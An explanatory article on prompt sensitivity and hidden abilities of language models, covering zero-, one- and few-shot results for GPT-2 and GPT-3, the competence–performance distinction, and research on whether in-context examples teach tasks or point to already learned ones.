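# Prompt sensitivity and the hidden abilities of language models

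## What does it mean to draw an ability out of a language model?

A language model is a computer program that continues the text a user gives it, which is called the prompt. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers and hobbyists found that the same model could fail a task with one prompt and solve it with another.

OpenAI illustrates this with a riddle in a guide for developers. A juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. How many blue golf balls are there? A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model gave a wrong answer when it was given only the question. When the answer began with the words "Let's think step by step", the same model wrote that there were 8 golf balls and that 4 of them were blue.

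Success on one riddle could be luck, but *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested the same sentence on MultiArith, a collection of arithmetic word problems, and the share of correct answers rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. OpenAI's guide warns readers against concluding that a model which gets a simple logic question wrong is incapable of simple logic. Some early users of GPT-3 had already gone further, arguing that sampling a model's outputs can show that an ability is present but never that it is absent. If they are right, many confident statements about what models cannot do have very little evidence behind them, including some that developers make before they release a model.

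### From a prompt to an answer

A model does not read letters or whole sentences. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely it is to come next. The probability of a whole text is then a product, as Radford, Wu and colleagues set out in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2:

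p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text, s₁ to sₙ are its tokens, and the bar means "given". Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so researchers usually take logarithms and add them. If the two tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the answer has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. A log-probability closer to zero means the text is more likely. Researchers can use log-probabilities to measure how likely an answer is under a model without having the model write anything.

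To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Sampling means picking the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the probabilities first. The program raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. At a temperature of zero the program always takes the most likely token. Kojima and colleagues ran their tests this way, so random sampling cannot explain their result.

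A language model's wrong answers don't always come from random sampling. In *All your questions answered*, a June 2020 post on the blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane asked GPT-3 how many eyes a horse has. The prompt contained only the question, between "Q:" and "A:". One answer in ten was right, and the wrong ones included four and nine. Shane then lowered the temperature, which makes the output less random, until the answer stopped changing. The final answer was still wrong: four eyes, two in front and two in back.

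So the most likely continuation was wrong, at least for that prompt. Shane offers an explanation in the next post on AI Weirdness. After the horse question, the model sometimes added more questions with joke answers, as if the page were a list of jokes. This was a base model, trained only to predict text, and a base model will continue a joke as readily as an encyclopedia. It continued Shane's list of fake whale facts with more fake facts, but its continuation of the opening of Wikipedia's article on whales was almost entirely accurate. Most of the sentences in that continuation were near copies of Wikipedia, however, which makes the accuracy less impressive.

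Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, from July 2020, began every session with five factual question-and-answer pairs on presidents, life expectancy and baseball. GPT-3 then answered that a giraffe has two eyes. The earlier post asked about a horse instead, and neither post is a rigorous measurement. The factual prompt also had side effects, since with it GPT-3 said that a foot has two eyes and the sun has one.

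The model in the juggler example had been fine-tuned, so it was not a base model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Kojima and colleagues mostly used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The step-by-step sentence also helped the original GPT-3.

### How researchers measured ability before 2020

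Prompts like these played little part in how language systems were usually tested. Radford and colleagues describe the dominant method in 2019, which was to collect examples of a task done correctly, train a system to imitate them, and test it on new examples of the same kind. By then the system was often a language model already trained on a large body of text, in which case the training step was called fine-tuning. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), fine-tuning typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

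A score of this sort measures how well a model does a task after training on it, not what the model could do beforehand. Brown and colleagues point out that such a score can also exaggerate the model's skill at the underlying task, even when it is nominally at human level, because a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset may pick up accidental regularities in the data.

Radford and colleagues' work on GPT-2 suggested another way. They trained the model on the text of about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with other users' approval. They reasoned that such text contains many examples of completed tasks. For example, a news story may quote a politician in French and then give the English, so a model that predicts the story well has to be able to translate, at least a little. The model also wouldn't need a special component to be told which task to do. A system for many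 tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), and a language model already conditions on everything in its prompt, so the task description can go in the prompt with the input.

The test used no fine-tuning. The F1, ROUGE and BLEU scores in the table measure how closely an output matches reference answers written by people, and higher is better.

| Task | What the prompt held | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
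|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | The passage, the conversation so far, and "A:" | 55 F1 | 89 for people |
| Summarising news articles | The article and "TL;DR:" | 21.40 (average ROUGE) | 15.03 without "TL;DR:"; 20.98 for three random sentences; 32.75 for the best trained system |
| French to English translation | Example pairs, then the sentence to translate | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
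| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Example questions with answers, then the question | 4.1% correct | 30–50% for systems that look up documents |

"TL;DR" is short for "too long; didn't read", and writers often put it before a one-line summary of a long post. Adding it to the end of an article raised GPT-2's score on the summarising test by 6.4 points. This is good evidence that a few ordinary characters can switch a model from one behaviour to another. It is fairly weak evidence that GPT-2 could summarise, because the improved score was only just higher than the score for three sentences picked at random from the article, and the summaries often confused details such as how many cars were in a crash.

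The other results were similarly mixed. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems, each trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. Its translation score was poor but still surprised Radford and colleagues, because they had deliberately filtered out pages that were not in English. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, about 1/500 of the amount common in research on translation without paired texts.

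OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the public announcement of GPT-2, attributed the model's reading, summarising and translation results to "simply … prompting the trained model in the right way". The GPT-2 paper was more cautious. It called the performance far from usable in practice and treated it as a baseline for what the model might do, with the upper limit unknown.

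Radford and colleagues called all of these tests zero-shot because the model's weights never changed, even though two of the prompts contained examples. A year later, Brown and colleagues defined the terms in the way that is now standard. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no solved examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has several. Their few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 examples, which was as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once. In-context learning means performing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and much better at in-context learning.

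### Competence and performance

A test score records what a model did. Saying that a new prompt "revealed" an ability also makes a claim about what the model could have done all along. Linguists have called this the difference between performance and competence since Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarises competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance as the constrained way speakers use that knowledge in practice. For example, someone who loses track halfway through a long sentence still knows English grammar.

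Performance on a test can overstate or understate ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who cheats and passes, and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Psychologists who study people guard against both mistakes. According to the same paper, researchers who study language models almost always guard only against the first. They ask whether a success was genuine but assume that a failure means the model lacks the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both mistakes and adds that comparisons with people are often uneven, since human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither.

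Not everyone accepts that the distinction applies to machines. Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. This is partly persuasive, because nerves can make a person misuse grammar they know, whereas a model has no nerves and the same weights produce everything it writes. But the same weights produced both a wrong and a right answer to the juggler riddle, and it is hard to see why the wrong one should better reflect the model's competence. One could reply that the model is competent only when the prompt includes the magic sentence, but that seems to reintroduce the distinction.

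*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), which quotes Katzir's objection, proposes a more exact distinction between competence and performance. Competence would be the information in the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of text, and performance would be what it writes in response to a prompt. To test a model's grammar, for instance, one can ask it whether "The keys is on the table" is correct, or compare the log-probability of that sentence with the log-probability of "The keys are on the table". *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a case where this distinction matters. A base model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format may still assign the higher probability to the right completion.

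The proposal requires access to a model's probabilities, which is why the 2023 paper urges researchers to use open models. It also works best when the candidate answers are short and known in advance. Comparing two sentences can't show, for example, whether a model is able to write a large working program.

Researchers can also look for an ability inside the model. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compares asking a model about language, reading its probabilities, and probing its internal activity for the relevant information. The models did worst when asked, better when judged by their probabilities, and best when probed. Fine-tuning them to follow instructions improved their performance on the first two tests but did not significantly change the probing results. This would be expected if such fine-tuning mostly makes existing knowledge easier to access, though a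 probe can also detect information that the model never uses when it writes.

A latent ability is one that a trained model has but does not show under the prompts and settings in use. Elicitation is the effort to get the model to show it through prompting, sampling, tools or fine-tuning.

It can be hard to say whether a model already "has" an ability. A prompt that contains the answer does not draw out an ability. "Let's think step by step" contains no information about balls, halves or colours, so the solution to the riddle must have come from the model and the extra text it wrote. Fine-tuning on thousands of solved problems is much harder to interpret, because the training may have created the ability. A few-shot prompt falls somewhere in between. Brown and colleagues got their best results with such prompts, and they deliberately chose terms that left open whether GPT-3 was learning a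 new task from the examples or recognising one it had met in training.

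## What could GPT-3 do that earlier tests had missed?

GPT-3 was mostly a much larger GPT-2. Brown and colleagues kept nearly the same design but raised the number of parameters, or weights, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. They also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and gave each of the eight 300 billion tokens of training text. Then they tested the models on more than two dozen existing tests and some new ones of their own, with zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts. They did no fine-tuning, so any difference between a model's scores on the same test had to come from the prompt.

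For few-shot prompts, the researchers drew the solved examples at random, usually a new set for each question. Where they could, they tried several numbers of examples on spare questions and kept the number that worked best, so the few-shot scores already reflect a small search for a good prompt. When a question had fixed options, they compared the probabilities the model gave each one. When the model had to write an answer, they used beam search, which keeps the four most likely partial answers at every step, without random sampling.

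"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" warned that a zero-shot prompt can be "unfairly hard". Without an example, even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may not know what to include or how to lay it out.

### Predicting the last word

This kind of ambiguity measurably lowered scores on LAMBADA, a test in which the task is to guess the last word of a passage. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, collected 10,022 passages from unpublished novels. They kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word after reading all of it, and ten others failed to guess it from the final sentence alone, with three tries each. About one candidate passage in 25 met both conditions. In one of them, the narrator sits under a tree with a breakfast of toast, fruit and cold water, and the last sentence begins "It almost made up for the lack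 of". The missing word is "coffee". None of the language models Paperno and colleagues tested got more than 1% right.

GPT-2 got 52.66%. Radford and colleagues found that most of its errors were sensible continuations that could not end the sentence. (A model might continue "the lack of" with "hot", as in "hot coffee".) Nothing in the prompt indicated that the next word had to be the last. When they added a filter that banned common words of this sort, the score rose to 63.24%, so more than ten points of the original shortfall had little to do with understanding the story.

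Brown and colleagues replaced the filter with a prompt that presented the task as filling in a blank, with an arrow before the answer, as in "Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". After several examples, a model can infer that exactly one word is wanted. GPT-3 scored 86.4% with 15 examples, up from 76.2% zero-shot, when the prompt was only the passage. The best earlier result was 68.0%, from a model with 17 billion parameters.

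With one example in the new format, however, GPT-3 scored only 72.5%, worse than with none. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. This seems plausible because a plain passage from a novel looks like the model's training text, while blanks and arrows are unusual. A single example may replace the familiar format without making the new one clear.

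The smallest model's score fell from 42.7% on plain passages to 22.0% in the fill-in-the-blank format, whether it saw one example or 15. The format also lowered the score of the model with 1.3 billion parameters, but it raised the scores of all the models with 2.7 billion or more. The best prompt for LAMBADA therefore depends on the model, and anyone who compares models using one prompt is partly measuring how well the prompt suits each of them.

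Brown and colleagues give no score for the new format without examples, so we can't tell how much of GPT-3's ten-point gain came from the format and how much from the examples. The rise from 72.5% to 86.4% is easier to interpret because only the number of examples changed.

### Facts and sums

The examples made an even larger difference on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that GPT-3 had to answer from memory. It got 14.4% right zero-shot, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% with 64. For one question, it had to name the school that Burne Hogarth established (the School of Visual Arts). Solved examples about other people don't supply that fact, so GPT-3 must have stored many such facts during training. Someone who tested it only zero-shot would have concluded that it knew about one answer in seven, when it could give more than two in five.

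On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the scores were 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%, a much smaller gain than on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were less like GPT-3's training text. Strict marking may also matter. TriviaQA accepts more than a dozen versions of the name Marcel Duchamp, including "R. Mutt", but a reference answer in Natural Questions, a third set, gives an actress's birth name, her dates of birth and death, and then her stage name. A model could easily know who played the part but not know that the answer had to include all of those details.

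Arithmetic has no such trouble with style, which makes the results more surprising. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems of each type, asked them in the form "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers. GPT-3 scored as follows, in per cent:

| Problem | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
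| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Three one-digit numbers, such as 6+(4*8) | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

Although a person would find the zero-shot question complete and unambiguous, adding one solved problem raised GPT-3's score on three-digit addition from 34.2% to 65.5%. One example can hardly teach addition, but it can indicate that the text is a list of correct answers. A base model needs some indication of that, as Shane's horse question showed.

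GPT-3 seems unlikely to have memorised enough answers to explain scores of 80% or 94%. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, though they searched for only two ways of writing each problem and would have missed a table of sums in another layout. They also point out that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1 when it got an answer wrong, and take this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. This second argument is weaker, because I would expect the same mistake from a program that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column.

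### How much came from size?

GPT-2 had scored far lower on similar tests. With example questions in the prompt, it answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly, while GPT-3 answered 29.9%. On French-to-English translation, again with examples, GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU and GPT-3 scored 39.2. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 F1 and GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples. Adding examples raised GPT-3's score by only 3.5 points. These comparisons tested both models in much the same way, so most of the improvement has to come from the model.

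Besides being larger than GPT-2, GPT-3 was trained on more text, and 7% of it was in languages other than English, which Radford and colleagues had tried to filter out of GPT-2's data. The GPT-3 family also includes a 1.3-billion-parameter model, slightly smaller than GPT-2, which answered 9.7% of Natural Questions with 64 examples in the prompt. The newer training data and the longer prompt might therefore explain the rise from GPT-2's 4.1% to 9.7%, and size might explain the much larger rise from there to 29.9%.

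Brown and colleagues published scores for every model size, which makes it possible to compare the effect of a bigger model with the effect of a better prompt. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Test and prompt | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 42.7 | 63.6 | 67.1 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| LAMBADA, few-shot | 22.0 | 57.0 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
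| WebQuestions, zero-shot | 1.8 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 14.4 |
| WebQuestions, few-shot | 5.5 | 19.6 | 24.8 | 33.5 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA, zero-shot | 4.2 | 19.7 | 31.3 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| TriviaQA, few-shot | 7.0 | 32.1 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 71.2 |

On WebQuestions, models with 1.3 billion and 760 million parameters did better with examples than the full GPT-3 did without them (zero-shot). The 760-million-parameter model, less than a two-hundredth of GPT-3's size, scored 15.9%. On TriviaQA, no model smaller than GPT-3 matched its zero-shot score, however many examples the smaller model had. Arithmetic followed the same pattern as TriviaQA. Even with examples, the 13-billion-parameter model solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of every other type.

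Brown and colleagues also noticed that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grows with model size. Averaged over 42 tests, the zero-shot score rose steadily with size, and the few-shot score rose faster. They suggest that larger models may be better at in-context learning, but caution against treating the average as a rigorous measure. If the pattern is general, zero-shot tests understate the abilities of large models by more points than those of small ones.

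The table only partly supports the idea that the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores grows with model size. On WebQuestions, the gap grew from 3.7 points in the smallest model to 27.1 in the largest. On TriviaQA, it grew to 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters and then shrank to 6.9, and on LAMBADA it stayed at around ten points from 2.7 billion parameters upwards. The result also depends on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio. The few-shot score on WebQuestions was about three times the zero-shot score in both the smallest and the largest model, so the largest gained no more from its examples in relative terms.

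Nostalgebraist, a machine-learning practitioner who blogs under that name, made a broader version of this complaint in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The post pointed out that the average over 42 tests hid great variation, and that on some tests few-shot performance had almost stopped improving by 175 billion parameters, well below what fine-tuned models could do. Commenters replied that GPT-3 succeeded on several other tests where all the smaller models had failed, and that nobody had predicted how scores would change with model size.

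Nostalgebraist wrote that GPT-2 had already shown wide knowledge and responded to the nuances of a prompt in everyday use, and that the benchmarks were a contrived setting in which models of that size did badly anyway. This is a stronger claim about hidden ability than any in the GPT-3 paper, but it is based on one user's experience rather than measurement.

### Where examples did not help

On some tests, examples improved GPT-3's scores only slightly. On the high-school part of RACE, a set of English exam questions, it scored 45.5% zero-shot, 45.9% with one example and 46.8% few-shot, against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system. On QuAC, a set of conversations between a student and a teacher about a text, it scored 41.5 F1 zero-shot and 44.3 few-shot, against 74.4 for the best fine-tuned system.

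Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 was particularly weak at comparing two pieces of text. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every model smaller than GPT-3 scored about 33%, the same as guessing. GPT-3 did somewhat better on the hardest round, closing almost half the gap between guessing and the best known result. On Word-in-Context (WiC), where a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, no better than guessing.

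Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings for WiC and none worked well. They suspected this was because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and a model that reads in both directions might be better at looking back and comparing. They may be right, but they tried only a few of the possible phrasings, and a commenter on Nostalgebraist's post reported that a user named Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on WiC with a different prompt. The test also has some oddities. In the example that Brown and colleagues print, one sentence has an outfitter supplying a safari and the other has an outfitter selling walking boots. The official answer is that the word is used differently in the two sentences, but many careful readers would disagree.

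### Had GPT-3 seen the answers?

Training data taken from much of the web may include the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to remove them from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They therefore made a clean version of each test by dropping every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, and checked whether GPT-3 did worse on the remaining questions.

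This procedure flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the tests, but most scores hardly changed. Many of LAMBADA's passages really were in the training data, but GPT-3's score on the clean ones was within 0.5% of its overall score. The procedure also flagged over 90% of the questions in three reading tests, including QuAC, but in every case that Brown and colleagues inspected, the training data contained only the passage and not the questions and answers.

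Brown and colleagues had more doubt about two results and marked them with an asterisk. Winograd, a test of what a pronoun refers to, was marked because 132 of its 273 questions were in the training data in a different format. PIQA, a test of everyday physics, was marked because the score fell by three points on the clean questions. A model 25 times smaller, with much less room to memorise, showed a similar fall, so the flagged questions may just have been easier. On other tests, the clean questions could be the easier ones, which would hide the effect of memorisation. Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely because so many of the differences were close to zero.

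Contamination is a poor explanation for the differences between prompts. GPT-3 had the same training data whether its prompt contained no examples or 64, and if it had memorised an answer, it might have given that answer with the zero-shot prompt too.

### Learning or recognising

Brown and colleagues did not settle whether GPT-3 was learning tasks from the examples or recognising tasks it had already learned in training. They describe a spectrum between the two and expect GPT-3's place on it to vary from task to task. The ability to translate must come from training, since 64 pairs of sentences in a prompt are far too few to learn French from.

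Brown and colleagues thought that tasks with invented or scrambled words were the most likely to show real learning. In one, GPT-3 had to turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably". It solved 3.7% of such words with no examples, 21.7% with one and 37.9% with 100. When it had to remove stray symbols from between the letters of a word, it scored 8.3%, 45.4% and 67.2%. Text like this is probably rare on the web, and GPT-3 processes words as tokens instead of single letters, which makes the tasks harder. They concluded that the model appears to learn these tasks from the prompt.

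The low zero-shot scores don't establish whether the examples taught GPT-3 a new skill or corrected a misleading instruction. GPT-3 was told to "unscramble the letters into a word" even when the letters were already in order and the task was to delete the symbols between them. The same instruction came with words spelled backwards, on which GPT-3 scored below 0.5% with or without examples.

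## Do the examples in a prompt teach a task or point to one already learned?

Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples in a prompt teach a model a new task or help it recognise one it has already learned. The answer affects what a higher few-shot score means. If the examples help the model find an ability it already had, the zero-shot test missed that ability. If they teach the model the task, the zero-shot test was accurate, and the model gained the ability while reading the prompt.

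### Translating without examples

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that examples mainly help GPT-3 locate a task it already knows, which they called "task location", and often teach it nothing new. They tested this on French-to-English translation by leaving the examples out. Their simplest prompt had "French:" and the sentence to translate on one line, and "English:" on the next.

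They measured the results in BLEU, which counts how many of a translation's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the human version, and penalises translations that are too short. The scale goes from 0 to 100, and a good translation can lose many points by using different words from the reference. These are the scores for Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models:

| Prompt | No examples | 1 | 10 | 64 |
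|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, scores published by OpenAI | 22.4 | 31.4 | – | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun by Reynolds and McDonell | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 | – |
| "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 | – |
| "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates…" | 32.9 | – | – | – |

With no examples, the "French:" and "English:" prompt scored more than five points higher than OpenAI's format did with ten. Adding ten examples to the "French:" and "English:" prompt raised its score by only 0.1 points, and adding one lowered it. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model was treating the single example as the start of a story and the next sentence as its continuation.

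This is strong evidence that Curie could already translate French and that OpenAI's zero-shot prompt was a poor test of that ability. The evidence that examples add nothing is much weaker. OpenAI's published score with 64 examples was higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell obtained, and limits on their access to the model kept them from trying that many. They also scored lower than OpenAI with supposedly identical prompts, so the remaining gap could come from the extra examples or from a difference in the set-up. They guessed that Curie was the 13-billion-parameter model, while later researchers thought it was the 6.7-billion-parameter one, for which OpenAI's 64-example score was 36.4. On a smaller model, Babbage, the "French:" and "English:" prompt scored 23.5 without examples, slightly below the 25.1 for ten examples in OpenAI's format. Reynolds and McDonell published scores for only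 one task, though they wrote that they had seen the same pattern in many others.

### Examples as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea of locating a task a mathematical form. They suppose that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and that a model must infer the concept to predict the rest of the document. A model that reads a prompt would do the same:

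p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum is over all the concepts the model has learned (the paper uses an integral, to cover a continuous range of concepts). The model weights the prediction from each concept by how probable that concept is, given the prompt. This is Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis becomes more probable when it predicts the evidence better than the alternatives.

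Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model considers only two concepts: the sentences give people's nationalities, with an initial probability of 20%, or their occupations, with 80%. If each example is ten times as likely under the nationality concept, the first changes the odds on nationality from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%, and the second changes them to 100:4, or 96%. If the probability of "Polish" is 90% under the nationality concept and 1% under the other, its overall probability rises from 19% to 65% and then 87%. In this calculation, the examples raise the probability of the nationality concept without changing the model's knowledge of Marie Curie.

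Xie and colleagues proved that a model of this kind makes the best possible prediction when given enough examples, as long as the right concept is distinct enough from the others. They also trained small models on artificial text with hidden concepts, and the models then learned from examples in their prompts. But the proof assumes that the model already learned the right concept in training. It explains how examples could select a known task, but it doesn't rule out that real models also learn new tasks from examples.

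The answer also depends on how broad a concept can be. "Sort these texts into whatever two groups the examples show" might count as a concept, and a model that applied it would be learning from the examples in any ordinary sense.

The formula describes some real models well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit an unusual personality, such as a narcissist's. The model's answers changed slowly at first and then switched quickly, as expected if evidence is building up for an initially unlikely concept. A Bayesian formula fitted to part of the data predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. However, Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours that a capable model could already produce.

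### When the examples are wrong

If examples only identify a task, errors in them should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* with six models, from 774 million parameters to the full GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They put 16 examples in the prompt and replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same set of options, so an enthusiastic film review might be labeled "negative".

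With randomly labelled examples, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and scores were still generally much better than with no examples.

Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the examples. When they replaced the texts with random sentences from elsewhere, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. When they removed either the texts or the labels, the models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to find out what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the link between texts and labels in training,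 and that simple zero-shot tests do not always reveal this.

There were exceptions to the averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on classifying the sentiment of financial news. The choice of tasks also limits the findings, because a model that already knows what a positive review looks like has little need to learn it from the prompt. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a task it didn't know.

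### Learning a new rule

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, made the examples contradict what the models had learned. They reversed every label in the prompt, such as "positive" for "negative", but scored the answers against the original labels. A model that followed the examples perfectly would get almost everything wrong. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the reversed rule. Small models largely ignored the reversal, and the original GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance.

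In another experiment they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", whose meanings give no hint of the answer. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, two smaller models in OpenAI's Codex family scored about the same as guessing, while the most capable one scored over 80%. That model could only have learned from the prompt which label stood for which answer.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed parts of both earlier studies. They repeated the random-label test, measuring both accuracy and the probability each model gave to the correct label. When a model could do the task with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered this probability. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues found little drop in performance because they measured only accuracy,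 stopped at 16 examples and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters.

They found, contrary to Wei and colleagues, that small models also respond to reversed labels and that large models never fully follow them. Even with as many examples as would fit, the models remained less certain about reversed labels than about normal ones. Later, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters could learn reversed labels on some tasks. Size still seems to help, since *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that larger models override their training more easily.

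However, text-davinci-002 had to learn very little from the prompt to follow reversed labels. It had already learned in training to tell a good review from a bad one, so it only had to learn from the prompt that the two labels were swapped.

Kossen and colleagues also took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to say who had written each one. The messages had never been public, so no model could have learned the two writing styles in training. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the LLaMa-2 models improved as the number of examples grew. Models presumably learn in training that people write differently, but they had to learn from the prompt which habits belonged to which author.

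### Separating the two effects

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately on 16 datasets. With random labels, a model can only recognise the task. With numbers as labels and no description of the task, it has to learn from the example pairs. Scores with random labels were better than guessing even for models with 350 million parameters, but hardly rose with more parameters or more examples. Scores with numbers as labels started lower and rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with numbers as with the normal labels. Pan and colleagues caution that this learning might be an advanced kind of recognition, in which the model matches the new pattern to something from its training.

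Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two effects in attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. When they disabled the 3% of heads in Llama3-8B most involved in recognising the possible labels, the share of answers that were possible labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the 3% most involved in choosing the correct label lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still possible labels.

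They also copied the output of the recognition heads from prompts with examples into runs without any. This raised zero-shot accuracy to about the few-shot level, which suggests that the model had failed without examples mostly because it hadn't identified the possible answers. When the model had to write a film review, copying the learning heads' output helped more, which makes sense because a review has no short list of possible answers to recognise.

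### Hundreds of examples

Later models accept much longer prompts, which leave more room for teaching. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) raised the number of examples from 10 to 1,000, which improved a version of Llama-2 by an average of 36.8 points across five classification datasets. They attribute the gain mainly to the model looking up similar examples. When they let each example draw only on others near it in the prompt, accuracy hardly changed, so the model probably wasn't combining the whole set into a general rule.

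Translation gives a clearer view of both effects. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, tested translation from English into ten languages that are rare in training data. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash for two of them, in chrF++, a measure like BLEU that also compares runs of letters:

| Language | No examples | 1 | 5 | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
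|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamazight (Morocco) | 2.6 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 31.1 | 35.1 | 38.2 |
| Oro (Nigeria) | 13.6 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 31.6 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

In the zero-shot test, the model wrote valid Tamazight in the Latin alphabet, but the reference translations used the Tifinagh script, so it scored as if it knew almost no Tamazight. A single example in the prompt was enough to make it switch to Tifinagh.

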